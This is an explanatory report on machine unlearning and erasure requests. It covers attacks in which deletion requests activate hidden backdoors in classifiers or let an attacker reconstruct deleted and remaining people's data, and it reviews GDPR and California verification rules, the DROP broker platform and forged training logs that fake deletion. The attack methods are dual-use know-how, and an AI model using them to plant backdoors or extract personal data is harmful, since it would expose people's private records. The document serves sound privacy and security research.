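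Batching deletions works best against attacks meant to increase the operator's computation. An operator that processes deletions once a week retrains at most 52 times a year, however many planted records people withdraw, and can normally still meet the GDPR's one-month deadline. With SISA, it retrains each affected sub-model once per batch. *ERASER* (2023) describes how colluding users could respond by spreading their requests over time and across the sub-models, so that the operator can combine few of them. A fixed schedule removes the advantage of spreading requests over time, but spreading them across sub-models can still force the operator to retrain every sub-model in each batch, which takes about as much computation as one full retraining.

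Batching deletion requests does little against hidden backdoors, because the operator still removes the camouflage a few days later. Mixing in other people's requests may not help much either. Liu and colleagues' attack, which requires no planted data, still succeeded about 75% of the time when 60% of the deleted pictures came from honest users.

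## Proofs and experiments: deletions that expose other people's data

A deletion request can leak personal data even when nobody has planted or altered anything. Suppose a chess club publishes the combined age of its five members, which is 214. One member leaves and asks the club to erase their data, and the club correctly publishes a new total of 147. Anyone who saw both totals can subtract to learn that the person who left is 67. Security researchers call this *differencing*.

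If the club publishes the median instead, the leak affects someone else. The median, or middle value, is 40 at first. After the 67-year-old leaves, four members remain, and the club publishes the lower of the two middle values, 34, which is the age of a member who made no request. Members could also do this on purpose. If the three oldest left one after another, the median would drop to 34, stay there and then drop to 21, and the three would know both remaining ages.

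*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) starts with the median as an example, then proves a much stronger result. For some tasks, exact retraining lets someone who controls a few records rebuild almost the whole dataset through deletion requests. Experiments on trained models have found narrower leaks, which affect both people whose records are deleted and people whose records remain. Large public chatbots meet few of the conditions for these attacks, but a small model that its operator retrains after each withdrawal may meet most of them.

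### What the theorem proves

A critic could blame the median rather than the deletion, because the median reveals one member's exact age before anyone leaves. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this objection with an extreme rule that publishes nothing while the dataset has *n* records and everything once it has fewer. A single deletion would expose everybody, but only because the rule is absurd. They therefore looked for a task that is safe until somebody asks for a deletion.

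Their test of safety is *differential privacy*, in which the operator adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the result. A method *A* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0, one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. A small *δ* allows rare exceptions.

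The theorem shows that an operator can solve the task accurately once with strong differential privacy. But if the operator must solve it accurately again after each deletion, an attacker can withdraw their own records one by one and rebuild almost all the others from the published results. The number of records the attacker needs can grow arbitrarily slowly as the dataset grows.

A machine unlearning method that perfectly imitates exact retraining also reproduces the leak. Cohen and colleagues show that many existing definitions of unlearning allow this leak.

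### Rebuilding a dataset with four numbers

The paper also describes a simpler attack, on a task called CountMod. The operator holds a list of numbers between 1 and *n*, with repeats allowed. It counts how often each number occurs and publishes how many of these counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Adding or removing one record changes the published figure by at most 1, so a little noise is enough to make a single release private.

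Let *n* = 4, and let the private records be *D* = {2, 3}. The attacker doesn't know *D* but has planted 12 copies of each number, 48 records in all. To find out how many of the numbers 1 and 2 are in *D*, the attacker asks the operator to delete two copies of each. The table shows how often each number occurs, with the remainder in brackets.

| Stage | Number 1 | Number 2 | Number 3 | Number 4 | Published figure |
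|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 (0) | 13 (1) | 13 (1) | 12 (0) | 0 |
| After deleting two copies each of 1 and 2 | 10 (1) | 11 (2) | 13 (1) | 12 (0) | 1 |
| After deleting one more copy of each | 9 (0) | 10 (1) | 13 (1) | 12 (0) | 0 |

The number of planted copies of each number starts as a multiple of 3, so a private record adds 1 to the remainder. Deleting two copies then leaves a remainder of 2 if the number is in *D* and 1 if it isn't. The published figure of 1 is how many of the numbers in {1, 2} are also in *D*. Deleting a third copy of each number resets the remainders, so the attacker can ask about another group. Four more questions, one for each number, would give 0, 1, 1 and 0, which identifies *D* exactly.

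Noise makes this harder, because an error of 10 hides an answer of 0 or 1. The attacker can instead ask about many large, overlapping groups and look for the dataset that best fits all the answers. Cynthia Dwork and Sergey Yekhanin showed in 2008 that *n* well-chosen questions are enough to recover almost all of a dataset of *n* numbers unless the typical error is around √*n* or more. For 10,000 numbers that is about 100, far more noise than is needed to keep a single release private.

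Nobody is likely to attempt this version, since it takes about 3*n*² planted records. With *n* = 10,000 possible numbers, the attacker would plant 300 million records to recover 5,000. The theorem's version needs far fewer but uses a stranger task. The dataset may contain special marker records, and the number of markers determines which batch of questions about the private data the operator must answer. Each time the attacker withdraws enough markers, the operator must answer a new batch. The attacker needs 3*kn*/*t* markers, where *t* is the number of questions in a batch and *k* is the error the operator may make in counting markers. With *n* = 1 billion, *k* = 11 and *t* = 100,000, the attacker needs 330,000 markers for a dataset with 500 million private records.

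Such a system would have to be built deliberately. The theorem proves that the usual definitions of unlearning don't rule out a near-total leak, but it doesn't prove that ordinary models leak this way.

A second example in the paper, closer to everyday practice, uses *k-means*, a common method that sorts data into groups around average points, called centres. The attacker holds some of the data, withdraws one point at a time and watches the centres move. Suppose the left-hand group has ten points with an average of 30. After the attacker withdraws a point from the right-hand group, the left-hand group has nine points with an average of 29. One point has switched groups, and its value is 10 × 30 − 9 × 29 = 39. The attacker can work out the group sizes by trying different values until the number of points that switched comes out as a whole number. In simulations, this exposed other people's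 points several times per run.

### Protecting the people who stay

An operator could apply differential privacy to the whole series of releases. That protects everyone, including the person who leaves, but the noise has to grow. For a running total, the error must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of deletions. For tasks like CountMod, it must be so large that the answers lose much of their value. The operator could also publish one private result and ignore every deletion request, which is safe and easy but defeats the purpose of the right to erasure.

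Cohen and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, which they call *undeleted-safe*. After seeing the first result and the deleted records, an attacker should learn nothing more about the remaining people from the later results. In symbols,

Sim(*A*(*D*), *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ) ≈ (*A*(*D*), *A*(*D*, *y*₁), …, *A*(*D*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ))

Here *y*₁ to *y*ₖ are the deleted records. Sim is a procedure that must convincingly imitate the whole series on the right, given only the first result and those records. The chess club's total passes because anyone who knows 214 and 67 can calculate 147, but the median fails because nobody could calculate 34 from 40 and 67.

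The definition allows a method that adds noise only once. Suppose the club adds 90 to the total of 214 and publishes 304. When the 67-year-old leaves, it subtracts 67 and publishes 237. If everyone except the 21-year-old left, the figure would be 111, and the unknown 90 would still hide that person's age. An attacker cannot average the noise away, because the club never draws new noise. An error of 90 would make a total for five people useless but would hardly matter for 100,000.

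The person who leaves is still exposed, since 304 − 237 is still 67. Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be free to make an informed decision to delete their data despite the risk. But few people who send an erasure request could know that it might reveal the record they want erased, so the decision would rarely be informed. The definition also ignores anything the first release reveals.

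This definition permits some useful services that stricter ones rule out, such as a bulletin board where people can post messages and later delete them. It also suits any model that an operator can calculate from a modest number of sums. For instance, the club could publish noisy counts for each age range, subtract people as they leave, and use the counts to find an approximate median. The paper offers no such method for neural networks.

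### Finding out who left

Most experiments on trained models begin with a simpler goal, *membership inference*, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, learning that a person's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis. The ordinary attack examines a single model and works badly when that model does about as well on new data as on its training data.

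Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, test an attack by someone who already has a record and wants to know whether it was deleted from a model. The attacker sends the record to the model's earlier and later versions and compares the probabilities they return. To learn how a deletion changes these probabilities, the attacker trains imitation models on similar data, removes records from them and trains a classifier on the differences.

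In the main tests, the researchers trained each original model on 5,000 records, then retrained it from scratch without one of them. The table gives the attack's score, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen deleted record above one that was never in the data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Data and type of model | Attack on one version | Attack on both versions |
|---|---|---|
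| Income records, decision tree | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Accident records, decision tree | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Instagram data from New York, logistic regression | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures, large neural network | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Handwritten digits, small neural network | 0.50 | 0.51 |

In the first three rows, the original model revealed almost nothing about whose data it was trained on. Deletion exposed the people who requested it, so they would have had more privacy if they had never asked. The digits are the exception, probably because one handwritten 7 among thousands hardly affects the model.

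Several things weakened the attack. On the Instagram data, its score against logistic regression fell from 0.97 to 0.84 when ten records were deleted at once. The score also fell against SISA, because a deletion changes only one of the sub-models behind each prediction. Giving users only the highest probability still left scores around 0.95. Giving them only the predicted label reduced the score to about 0.55, although Chen and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to estimate the probabilities from the labels. Training with differential privacy made the attack no better than guessing, but also made the models somewhat less accurate.

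### Recovering the deleted record

Membership inference requires the attacker to have the record already. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, recovered the record itself from linear regression, one of the simplest models there is. It predicts a number, such as a person's income, by multiplying each of their features by a weight and adding up the results. If *β*⁺ is the list of weights before the deletion and *β*⁻ the list after it, then

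*C*(*β*⁺ − *β*⁻) = *αx*

where *x* is the deleted record, *C* is a table that describes how the features vary together in the training data, and *α* is a single unknown number. The attacker doesn't have *C* but can estimate it from public data of the same kind.

The attacker still needs to find *α*. Most of these models include a constant feature that equals 1 for everybody, so the attacker scales the answer until the constant is 1. Suppose the calculation gives 0.02 for the constant, 0.9 for age and 0.8 for weekly working hours. Dividing all three by 0.02 gives an age of 45 and a 40-hour working week.

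Bertran and colleagues tried this on income data for three US states from the 2018 American Community Survey. When they fully retrained the model without one person's data, the attack recovered that person's features almost perfectly. Ordinary membership inference on the same kind of model did little better than guessing. For models that sort people into income levels, the formula holds only approximately, and the reconstructions were less exact, though many were still close.

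The attack also recovered recognisable pictures from simple image classifiers. These were only about 50% accurate on CIFAR-10, but operators often build similar models by training one new layer on top of a fixed, ready-made network.

If two people's records are deleted at the same time, the equation returns a blend of them, so the attack works best when the operator retrains after each request.

Deletions from deep neural networks are harder to reverse. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers two attackers. One is the company that hosts the model and sees its weights before and after the deletion. It treats the difference as an estimate of the deleted picture's influence on the weights, then searches for a picture that would have had a similar influence. After approximate unlearning, this recovered pictures in which the main object was often recognisable.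 After exact retraining, it worked only for training sets of 4 to 16 pictures, because retraining introduces random differences of its own.

The other attacker is an ordinary user who can only send queries and wants to know which category the deleted pictures belonged to. Before the deletion, the user makes ten images for each category by adjusting random noise until the model assigns it to that category with at least 99.9% confidence. Afterwards, the user sends these images again and picks the category in which the model's confidence has fallen most. The test used about 50 pictures per category. Each figure below is the share of ten categories that the user identified correctly.

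| Share of the category deleted | Approximate unlearning | Exact retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 30% |
| 50% | 100% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% |

Hu and colleagues tested three defences against the recovery of pictures and concluded that all of them heavily reduce the model's usefulness, but their own figures don't support this for one of them. Adding enough noise to blur the recovered pictures cut accuracy to about 93% of its previous level, and removing 80% of the weights cut it to 83%. But a little extra training on 100 new pictures blurred the recovered ones at least as well, and accuracy rose by 6% to 17% at the best settings. The extra training may have repaired damage from the unlearning, so it might help less after a gentler unlearning method.

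### People who stayed in the training data

The same comparisons can be used against people who made no request. When Chen and colleagues looked for records that remained in the data after one deletion, their attack scored below 0.6, only slightly better than guessing.

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, had much more success by withdrawing far more data. Their attacker asks the operator to delete 5% of the training set, then measures how much the model's confidence in the right answer changes for other pictures. After retraining, the model stays confident about pictures it has memorised, but its confidence about pictures it has never seen changes more, because it has lost some of what it learned. A small change therefore suggests that the picture is in the training data.

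The researchers used full retraining and tested equal numbers of pictures from inside and outside the training set, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the attack was right 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 82% to 86% when it used only one version of the model. On photographs of house numbers it was right 82% of the time, compared with 69% to 70%. The attack also worked well when only 2.5% of the data was withdrawn.

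The networks had memorised their training pictures completely, with 100% accuracy on them and 81% to 93% on new ones. This is why the attack on a single version already worked so well, and a model that memorises less should leak less. Differential privacy reduced the attack's success to 51% to 53%, but it cut the models' accuracy by 33 to 43 percentage points, which would make most of them useless.

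Honest withdrawals can also expose other people's data, even if nobody compares versions of the model. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Papernot and colleagues measured how easily an attacker could identify each of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 as training data. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed pictures, mostly unusual or mislabelled ones, and trained new models on the rest.

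The attack was set to wrongly identify only one in 10,000 pictures that had not been used in training. At first it identified 1.5% of the training pictures. Nearly all of those were among the 5,000 that were later removed, and the rate for the other 45,000 was 0.1%. After the removal, the rate for the 45,000 rose to 0.6% when it should have stayed the same, because with the most unusual pictures gone, others had become the unusual ones.

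Carlini and colleagues trained 200,000 models to get reliable measurements, and they ruled out random error as the cause. Removing 5,000 random pictures, or the 5,000 best-protected ones, had no such effect. This matters for erasure because the people most at risk have the most reason to ask for deletion. If they do, the researchers note, a privacy check that gave someone else a good result last year may no longer be valid.

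### When the old version is gone

Most of these attacks need both versions of the model. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider it unrealistic to assume an attacker has both, because operators normally overwrite the old version. They tried to work out from the new version alone which category the operator had removed all the data for. If each category were one person, as in some face recognition systems, this would reveal whose data had been removed. Their tests, however, used pictures of digits, clothing, animals and vehicles.

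For each category, their attacker constructs the input that the model most confidently assigns to it. If the category has been forgotten, even that input gets low confidence. They scored the attack by the share of the ten categories it correctly marked as kept or forgotten, and compared that with the 50% expected from guessing.

That comparison is too generous to the attacks, because an attacker who always answers "nothing was forgotten" gets nine out of ten right when the operator has removed one category. With access to the weights, the best method averaged 98.5%, clearly better than that. With queries alone, the average was 77% to 78%, which is worse. When the operator removed three categories, always answering "nothing was forgotten" would score 70%, and the query attack scored 74% to 76%. The experiments are good evidence that someone with the new weights can often tell which category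 was removed, but very weak evidence that an ordinary user can.

### How far public models meet the conditions

| Attack | What the attacker must see | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| CountMod | The result after each round of deletions | About 3*n*² planted records |
| Chen and colleagues | Probabilities from both versions | The target's record and similar data |
| Bertran and colleagues | Weights of both versions | Similar data, and one deletion at a time |
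| Hu and colleagues, pictures | Weights of both versions | Approximate unlearning, or a tiny training set |
| Xue and colleagues | Probabilities from both versions | Similar data, and 2.5% or more of the training set withdrawn |
| Zheng and colleagues, best method | Weights of the new version | Removal of a whole category |

None of these experiments involved a large language model, and chatbot developers do not appear to unlearn data on request. Successive models also differ so much in design and training text that the removal of one person's data would be very hard to detect.

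Getting two versions of a model is the easier part. A user can save a model's answers today and send the same questions again next month, and anyone can download successive versions of an open-weight model. An attacker who relies on saved answers to learn about a particular person must have asked the right questions before that person's data was removed. A survey, *Machine Unlearning* (2024), notes that getting both versions is sometimes impractical for an attacker who can only send queries.

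Someone who withdraws their own data to spy on the people who stay knows roughly when to compare the system's answers, because the GDPR sets a one-month deadline for handling the request. An outsider can only watch for changes in the answers and guess at the cause.

Getting control of enough records is harder for anyone who targets a chatbot. But in a model trained on the records of 200 patients, the 2.5% that was enough for Xue and colleagues would be five people.

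The most exposed operator is therefore probably a small one, such as a clinic or a credit company that publishes a simple model, or plain statistics, and updates them whenever someone withdraws. Processing deletions in weekly batches would also help here. The CountMod attacker needs a new result for every question, so 1,000 questions would take 19 years. Each person's record would also be mixed with those of everyone else who left that week. In a week when only one person leaves, the operator would do better to wait for more requests if the deadline allows.

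## Who checks that a request is legitimate?

The organisation that receives a request almost always makes the first decision about it, using evidence it holds. A regulator or court usually reviews that decision only after a complaint. A single request can raise five questions, and answering one does not settle the others. For instance, a man who proves his identity may still be asking a developer to forget pictures that he altered the day before.

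| Question | Who decides first | Evidence | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the requester the right person? | The controller, or a state identity service in California's DROP system | A login, a code sent to a known address, matching details | Regulator or court |
| May an agent act for them? | The controller | Signed permission, or confirmation from the person | Regulator or court |
| Was the data ever in the system? | The controller | A search of its files or stored fingerprints | Regulator, if it inspects the files |
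| Does an exemption or abuse rule apply? | The controller | Open claims, legal duties, the requester's conduct | Regulator, then the courts |
| Did the deletion happen? | The controller | Its own logs, tests on the model | Regulator, and independent auditors for California's data brokers from 2028 |

Courts have settled much of the law on abuse, especially with the intent test in *Brillen Rottler*, and Article 17(3) contains the exemptions that protect logs. The other questions depend more on practical checks.

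### Identity under the GDPR

Article 12(6) lets a controller ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about who is making a request. The doubts must concern that particular request, so a controller can't routinely demand a passport from everyone. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 01/2022* on the right of access, finalised in 2023, say that the check must be proportionate to the data and the risk. Under the guidelines, a copy of an identity document is generally inappropriate unless it is necessary, suitable and allowed by national law. Staff who check one should record that they did so and not keep the copy. A controller that asks promptly for more information can pause the one-month deadline until the person replies.

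Under Article 11, a controller that holds data but doesn't know whose it is does not have to collect or keep extra information just to answer requests. If it shows that it cannot identify the person, the rights in Articles 15 to 20 do not apply unless the person supplies information that identifies them. The right to object is less clear. Article 11 does not list it, but Article 12(2) seems to let a controller refuse any of these requests, including objections, if it can prove that it cannot identify the requester.

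Suppose a chatbot service stores conversations under random codes and keeps no table linking the codes to names. A user could help the service find a conversation by quoting an unusual sentence from it and the time they typed it. But a flatmate who had read the screen could quote the same sentence, so the service may still have reasonable doubts under Article 12(6) about whether the requester is the person who wrote it.

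### California's degrees of certainty

In California, a business has to act on a request to see, correct or delete data only if the request is a "verifiable consumer request". The state's regulations require more proof where a mistake would do more harm. If someone without an account asks which categories of data a business holds, the business needs a "reasonable degree of certainty" about who they are. It can get this by matching two details from the requester with reliable details in its own records, according to the copy of the rule in Prighter's *Verification for Non-Accountholders*.

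Requests to see the data itself need stronger verification. TrueVault's *Verifying Consumer Privacy Requests*, a guide by a compliance software company, gives the example of three matching details and a declaration signed under penalty of perjury. For deletion, the proof needed depends on what would be lost, so a request to delete family photos needs stronger proof than one to delete browsing history. A business that cannot verify a request to see data must refuse it and explain why. An opt-out from the sale of data needs no verification, which makes sense because a false one does the person little harm.

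Matching works only if the business chooses details that a stranger cannot find. James Pavur began his 2019 experiment with his fiancée's phone number and email addresses, so he would have passed a check that relied on those details alone.

According to Prighter's *General Rules Regarding Verification*, the regulations also require a business to delete any new information it collected for verification as soon as practical. The business may not require a notarised statement unless it pays for the notary, and it must take reasonable steps to detect fraudulent verification.

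Several companies have settled cases with the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) over how they checked requests. *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights* (Anderson and McCulloh, 2026), a staff presentation to the agency's board, lists Honda, the clothing company Todd Snyder, Ford and the data broker LocateSmarter. Honda and Todd Snyder had asked people for more information than necessary. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* describes a similar allegation against an Iowa broker over opt-outs. None of these cases appears to have been about a business that checked too little.

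### Agents

People can ask a lawyer, a relative or a privacy company to make a request for them. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 7063*, a business may ask the agent for the person's signed permission and ask the person to confirm it, but may not require a power of attorney. The agent may use the person's data only for the request, verification or fraud prevention under the same section. The GDPR has no detailed rules on agents, so national law decides what counts as authority. The European Data Protection Board tells controllers to check that authority, and accepts that they need not send data to an agent's online portal that is not secure enough.

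If a letter of authority may be forged, the controller can directly contact the person the agent claims to represent, as the UK's ICO advises. The controller then has to check that person's identity rather than the agent's authority, and this method fails if the controller has no address on file.

CalPrivacy received more than 40 comments on these rules and related topics, and commenters disagreed about how businesses should verify agents. In November 2026, Anderson and McCulloh recommended a free tool that would write a single request covering all of a person's rights. They also recommended prohibiting businesses from blocking or limiting requests from one email or internet address unless certain conditions are met. Such limits delay honest agents who act for hundreds of people, but they are also a defence against one sender making hundreds of false requests, so the effect of the prohibition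 would depend heavily on those conditions.

### One request to 650 data brokers

Data brokers collect and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Before 2026, Californians who wanted brokers to delete their data had to write to each one. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* found that, in their latest disclosures, about a quarter of roughly 570 registered brokers reported receiving no deletion requests.

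The Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) opened to the public on 1 January 2026, and brokers had to start processing its requests on 1 August. DROP separates the identity check from the request. The California Identity Gateway, which another state agency runs, first confirms that the person lives in California. DROP stores only the result, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026).

The person then enters details that brokers can search for, such as an email address and phone number. DROP sends a code to confirm that the person controls them, according to CalPrivacy's March 2026 slide presentation, *DROP Update*. People can also add a phone's advertising identifier or a car's identification number.

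DROP immediately turns each detail into a hash, a fingerprint like those used in tamper-evident logs. At least every 45 days, each broker downloads the hashes, computes hashes of its own records in the same way and looks for matches. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), if one person matches, the broker deletes everything it holds about them that is not exempt, and if several people match, it keeps the data but may no longer sell or share it.

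That compromise matters because people can share a name. Under a 2025 proposal, a broker holding data on two people with the same name and postcode but different birth dates would have had to delete one person's data at the other's request, according to JD Supra's *CPPA Proposes Accessible Deletion Mechanism Regulations for Data Brokers*. A comment to CalPrivacy raised the same concern about matching on common names. An opt-out is safer when a match is uncertain because the data still exists if the broker has the wrong person.

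The gateway confirms that the requester is a Californian, and the codes confirm that they control an inbox and a phone, but CalPrivacy does not describe a check on the car number. A neighbour could read that number through the windscreen and enter it. Deleting the owner's data from a marketing company would probably do little harm, but the owner could lose a record that they wanted a broker to keep.

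CalPrivacy counted more than 255,000 requests by 20 March and more than 550,000 sign-ups by early October. By late November, DROP had over 600,000 users, with an average of more than 200 deletions each, according to *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026).

White reports in *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike* that only 30% of brokers had begun processing requests in the first week. In October, CalPrivacy announced that at least one broker had deleted data about 99% of users and that at least 100 had done so for 70%. It described this as the result of three months, although only about two had passed since 1 August.

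These figures come from the brokers' own status reports, so they show what brokers claim to have deleted. CalPrivacy does not appear to have published how many people failed the residency check, or how many deletions affected the wrong person. Kelley Drye's *Getting Ready to Use the DROP* notes that brokers may lawfully keep data they need for security, and that many advertising brokers will find no match because they use their own identifiers.

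Deletion requests made through DROP do not cover AI models. Brokers must disclose whether they sell data to developers of generative AI, and must tell their own contractors to delete a person's data. A developer that bought the data earlier and trained a model on it is not one of those contractors, so the person would have to write to it separately.

### Checking a request takes data

To verify a request, a controller needs information to compare it with, but data protection law requires it to hold as little as possible. These aims conflict in three places.

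The most familiar check is of identity, but a passport copy gives the controller one more sensitive document. DROP avoids this by having one state service check residency and pass on only a yes or no. The same arrangement would suit requests about training data, where a developer has no account or address to check against. It would confirm who the requester is, but not which of several people with that name a document describes.

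To check whether data was ever in the system, an operator needs a copy or a fingerprint of it. Fingerprints failed in the tests by Huang and colleagues, and using a copy means keeping the data. That adds little extra storage for an operator that can retrain from scratch, since it needs the training data anyway. The conflict between holding less personal data and being able to check requests is sharpest for an operator that has deleted its training data. It can unlearn only by adjusting the existing weights, which is the method that altered requests exploit.

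A broker that erases a person completely will not recognise them when it next buys a list containing their name. DROP therefore requires brokers to keep the minimum data they need to continue honouring the deletion request. A California law signed in September 2026 lets other businesses keep a similar suppression list, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and extends the right of deletion to data that a business obtained from third parties.

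Fingerprints reduce the exposure but don't eliminate it. DROP cannot protect them with a secret salt, because brokers must be able to calculate the same fingerprints. Unless the calculation is deliberately slow, a dishonest broker could fingerprint every possible phone number to find out who had asked for deletion. CalPrivacy limits this risk by splitting the lists by type of identifier, so that a broker downloads only the types it already holds.

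### Wrong releases and wrong refusals

A stricter check prevents some wrongful releases and deletions, and causes more wrongful refusals. Different people pay for each mistake.

| Mistake | Who bears it | Are they likely to know? | Can anyone repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data to an impostor | The person whose data it is | Only if the controller finds out and tells them | No |
| Erasing records for an impostor | The account holder, and anyone who needed the records | At the next login, or never | Only during a waiting period or from another copy |
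| Changing a model on a malicious request | The model's other users | Rarely | Yes, if the operator kept the old version |
| Refusing a genuine access request | The requester | Yes | Yes, but perhaps too late for a lawsuit |
| Refusing a genuine erasure request or objection | The requester | Yes | Partly, unless the data has leaked or trained a model meanwhile |

Suppose a chatbot service receives 10,000 access requests a year, 20 of them from impostors. If it accepts any email that gives the right name, it sends 20 people's conversation histories to impostors. If it requires a login or a code sent to the registered address, it might stop 18 of the impostors. But if 3% of genuine requesters have lost access to both, it also turns away about 300 of them, roughly 17 for every impostor it stops.

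The strict rule is still better for conversation histories, because nobody can take back a leaked history, while most of the 300 could prove their identity in another way within a few weeks. A less strict rule is better for objections to training, because a false objection only leaves some posts out of the next model, while a wrongful refusal puts them into a model from which nobody can easily remove them.

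Complaints give regulators a lopsided view of these mistakes, because someone whose request a company refuses receives reasons and can complain, while someone whose data went to an impostor often doesn't know it. The GDPR requires the controller to report such a leak to the regulator if it puts the person at risk, usually within 72 hours, but only once the controller has noticed it.

Penalties can also encourage data brokers to approve doubtful deletion requests. A California broker that fails to delete a person's data faces a fine of $200 a day for each person, or $6 million for 1,000 people over 30 days. CalPrivacy's presentation lists no fine for deleting the wrong person's record.

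The waiting period that protects evidence in logs would also prevent some wrongful deletions if the controller sent notice of the request to the registered address during that period. It would not help with access requests, because the harm occurs when the data is released.

### Letting the service choose what to forget

If requesters have to supply the text that a language model should forget, they expose private material a second time. *From Anchors to Supervision* describes a method in which the service writes that text itself from a name and perhaps a short description.

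The service asks the model about the person many times and scores each item by how often it comes up. "Blank Space" scores 0.8 if it appears in eight of ten answers about the singer Taylor Swift. The service keeps every item above a set threshold, asks about Swift together with each one to find more, and links the results in a map of what the model has memorized. It uses the map to write short questions for the model to forget, each with Swift as the answer. It also writes questions about people close to her on the map, such as Ed Sheeran, for the model to keep.

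On a test about famous people, the model's score on facts it should forget fell from 0.68 to 0.33 with one common unlearning method, but only to 0.64 with text that the test's designers had prepared from Wikipedia. The larger drop came with losses on neighbouring facts, from 0.69 to 0.40, and on a general trivia test, from 0.41 to 0.17. Another prepared text did similar damage with the same method, so the method probably caused more of the damage than the text did. Either way, these losses fit poorly with the paper's claim that the model stays useful overall.

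Even when it has only a name to inspect, the service must confirm that the requester is entitled to have that name forgotten. Otherwise, a politician's rival could request the erasure. The method also only partly shows whether the data was ever in the system. If the model produces nothing consistent about an ordinary person, it may never have learned about them, or the questions may have failed to bring out what it learned. The map is itself a new file about the person, so the service should delete it afterwards.

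Inspecting the requester's own records may not be enough, as *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* showed in 2025 with image classifiers. The attacker hides a faint trigger in about 5% of the training pictures, spread across several categories and all correctly labelled. Later they ask the operator to forget ordinary, unaltered pictures, so a check of those pictures would find nothing wrong. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 28% of the time before the request and between 78% and 93% of the time afterwards, depending on which of five unlearning methods the operator used.

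Checks on the trained model did little better. One well-known detector never flagged the right category. The best defence reduced the attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 59%. This evidence is limited because the classifiers were poor to begin with, at about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The submitted pictures were clean versions of altered ones, so an operator that required an exact match with its training files would reject some of them. That would not stop the attack, which still worked well against SISA when Zhao and colleagues limited it to records the operator had used.

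### Proof that the data is gone

An auditor can search a database to confirm that a record is gone, but cannot check a model this way. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model's weights cannot show, even in principle, whether the model has unlearned a record, because different training data can produce the same weights.

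Their argument rests on how training works. At each step the developer takes a small batch of records, calculates for each one the change that would reduce the model's error, and applies the average:

*θ*(new) = *θ* − *η* × average gradient of the batch

Suppose a model has a single weight, and Anna's record is in a training batch of two. Her record has a gradient of 3 and the other has a gradient of 1, so the average is 2. Two other people's records, with gradients of 2.5 and 1.5, also average 2, so training on them would change the weight by the same amount. If the developer can find such a substitute for every batch that contained Anna's record, the same model could have come from training without it. Thudi and colleagues call this substitution *forging*, and found close substitutes for standard models and datasets.

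A dishonest operator could use substitute batches to fake a deletion. An auditor might ask for a training log that lists the batches and the weights after each step, then repeat the steps to check that they produce the recorded weights. The auditor must allow small differences because computers round numbers differently. The operator could hand over a log with the substitutes in place of Anna's batches, without changing the model.

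Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues later narrowed this result in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), which gave conditions under which no other batch could produce exactly the same step. Every step they sampled met the conditions, including some that the earlier approach would have counted as forgeable. Small differences also grew during later training until the final models were visibly different. So an auditor who allows almost no error may be able to reject a forged log, but needs the log, the data and closely matching hardware, because the weights alone are still not proof.

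Testing a model from outside can show requesters that their data is still there, but not that it has been erased. If the model no longer recites Anna's phone number, the operator may have erased the number, suppressed it with a filter or merely made it harder to extract.

In a cleverer test, a contributor marks their own pictures with a hidden trigger before the operator trains on them. If the classifier has ten categories and the trigger points to one of them, the trigger should produce that category about 10% of the time after a real deletion. The chance of it doing so in nine or more of 20 attempts would then be about one in 17,000. However, the attackers in the planted-data experiments used the same technique, so an operator that screens out such triggers would block the test too.

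These tests assume that the operator isn't trying to cheat them. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed two procedures that let an operator keep what the model had learned from the data and still pass both trigger tests and checks that repeat the training steps. Comparing a model to a retrained one has a more basic problem, because the auditor usually doesn't have the retrained model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) raises this problem and proposes a statistical test on the model's outputs instead.

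Thudi and colleagues conclude that an operator can prove only which procedure it ran, and suggest verifiable computation, a cryptographic way of proving that a computer ran a given program. In a simpler version, the operator would give an auditor a fingerprint of its list of training files before each run. The auditor could later confirm that Anna's file was not on the list and repeat a random sample of the training steps.

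California is preparing audits of this procedural kind for data brokers. From 2028, an independent auditor must examine each broker every three years. White reports that the draft rules cover deletion logs, status reports, tests of the deletion system and interviews with staff. The agency's proposal was still open in November 2026, when *California privacy agency proposes independent audits for data brokers* (Appel, 2026) described it. No comparable rule appears to require an outside audit when an AI developer reports that it has removed someone's data from a model.
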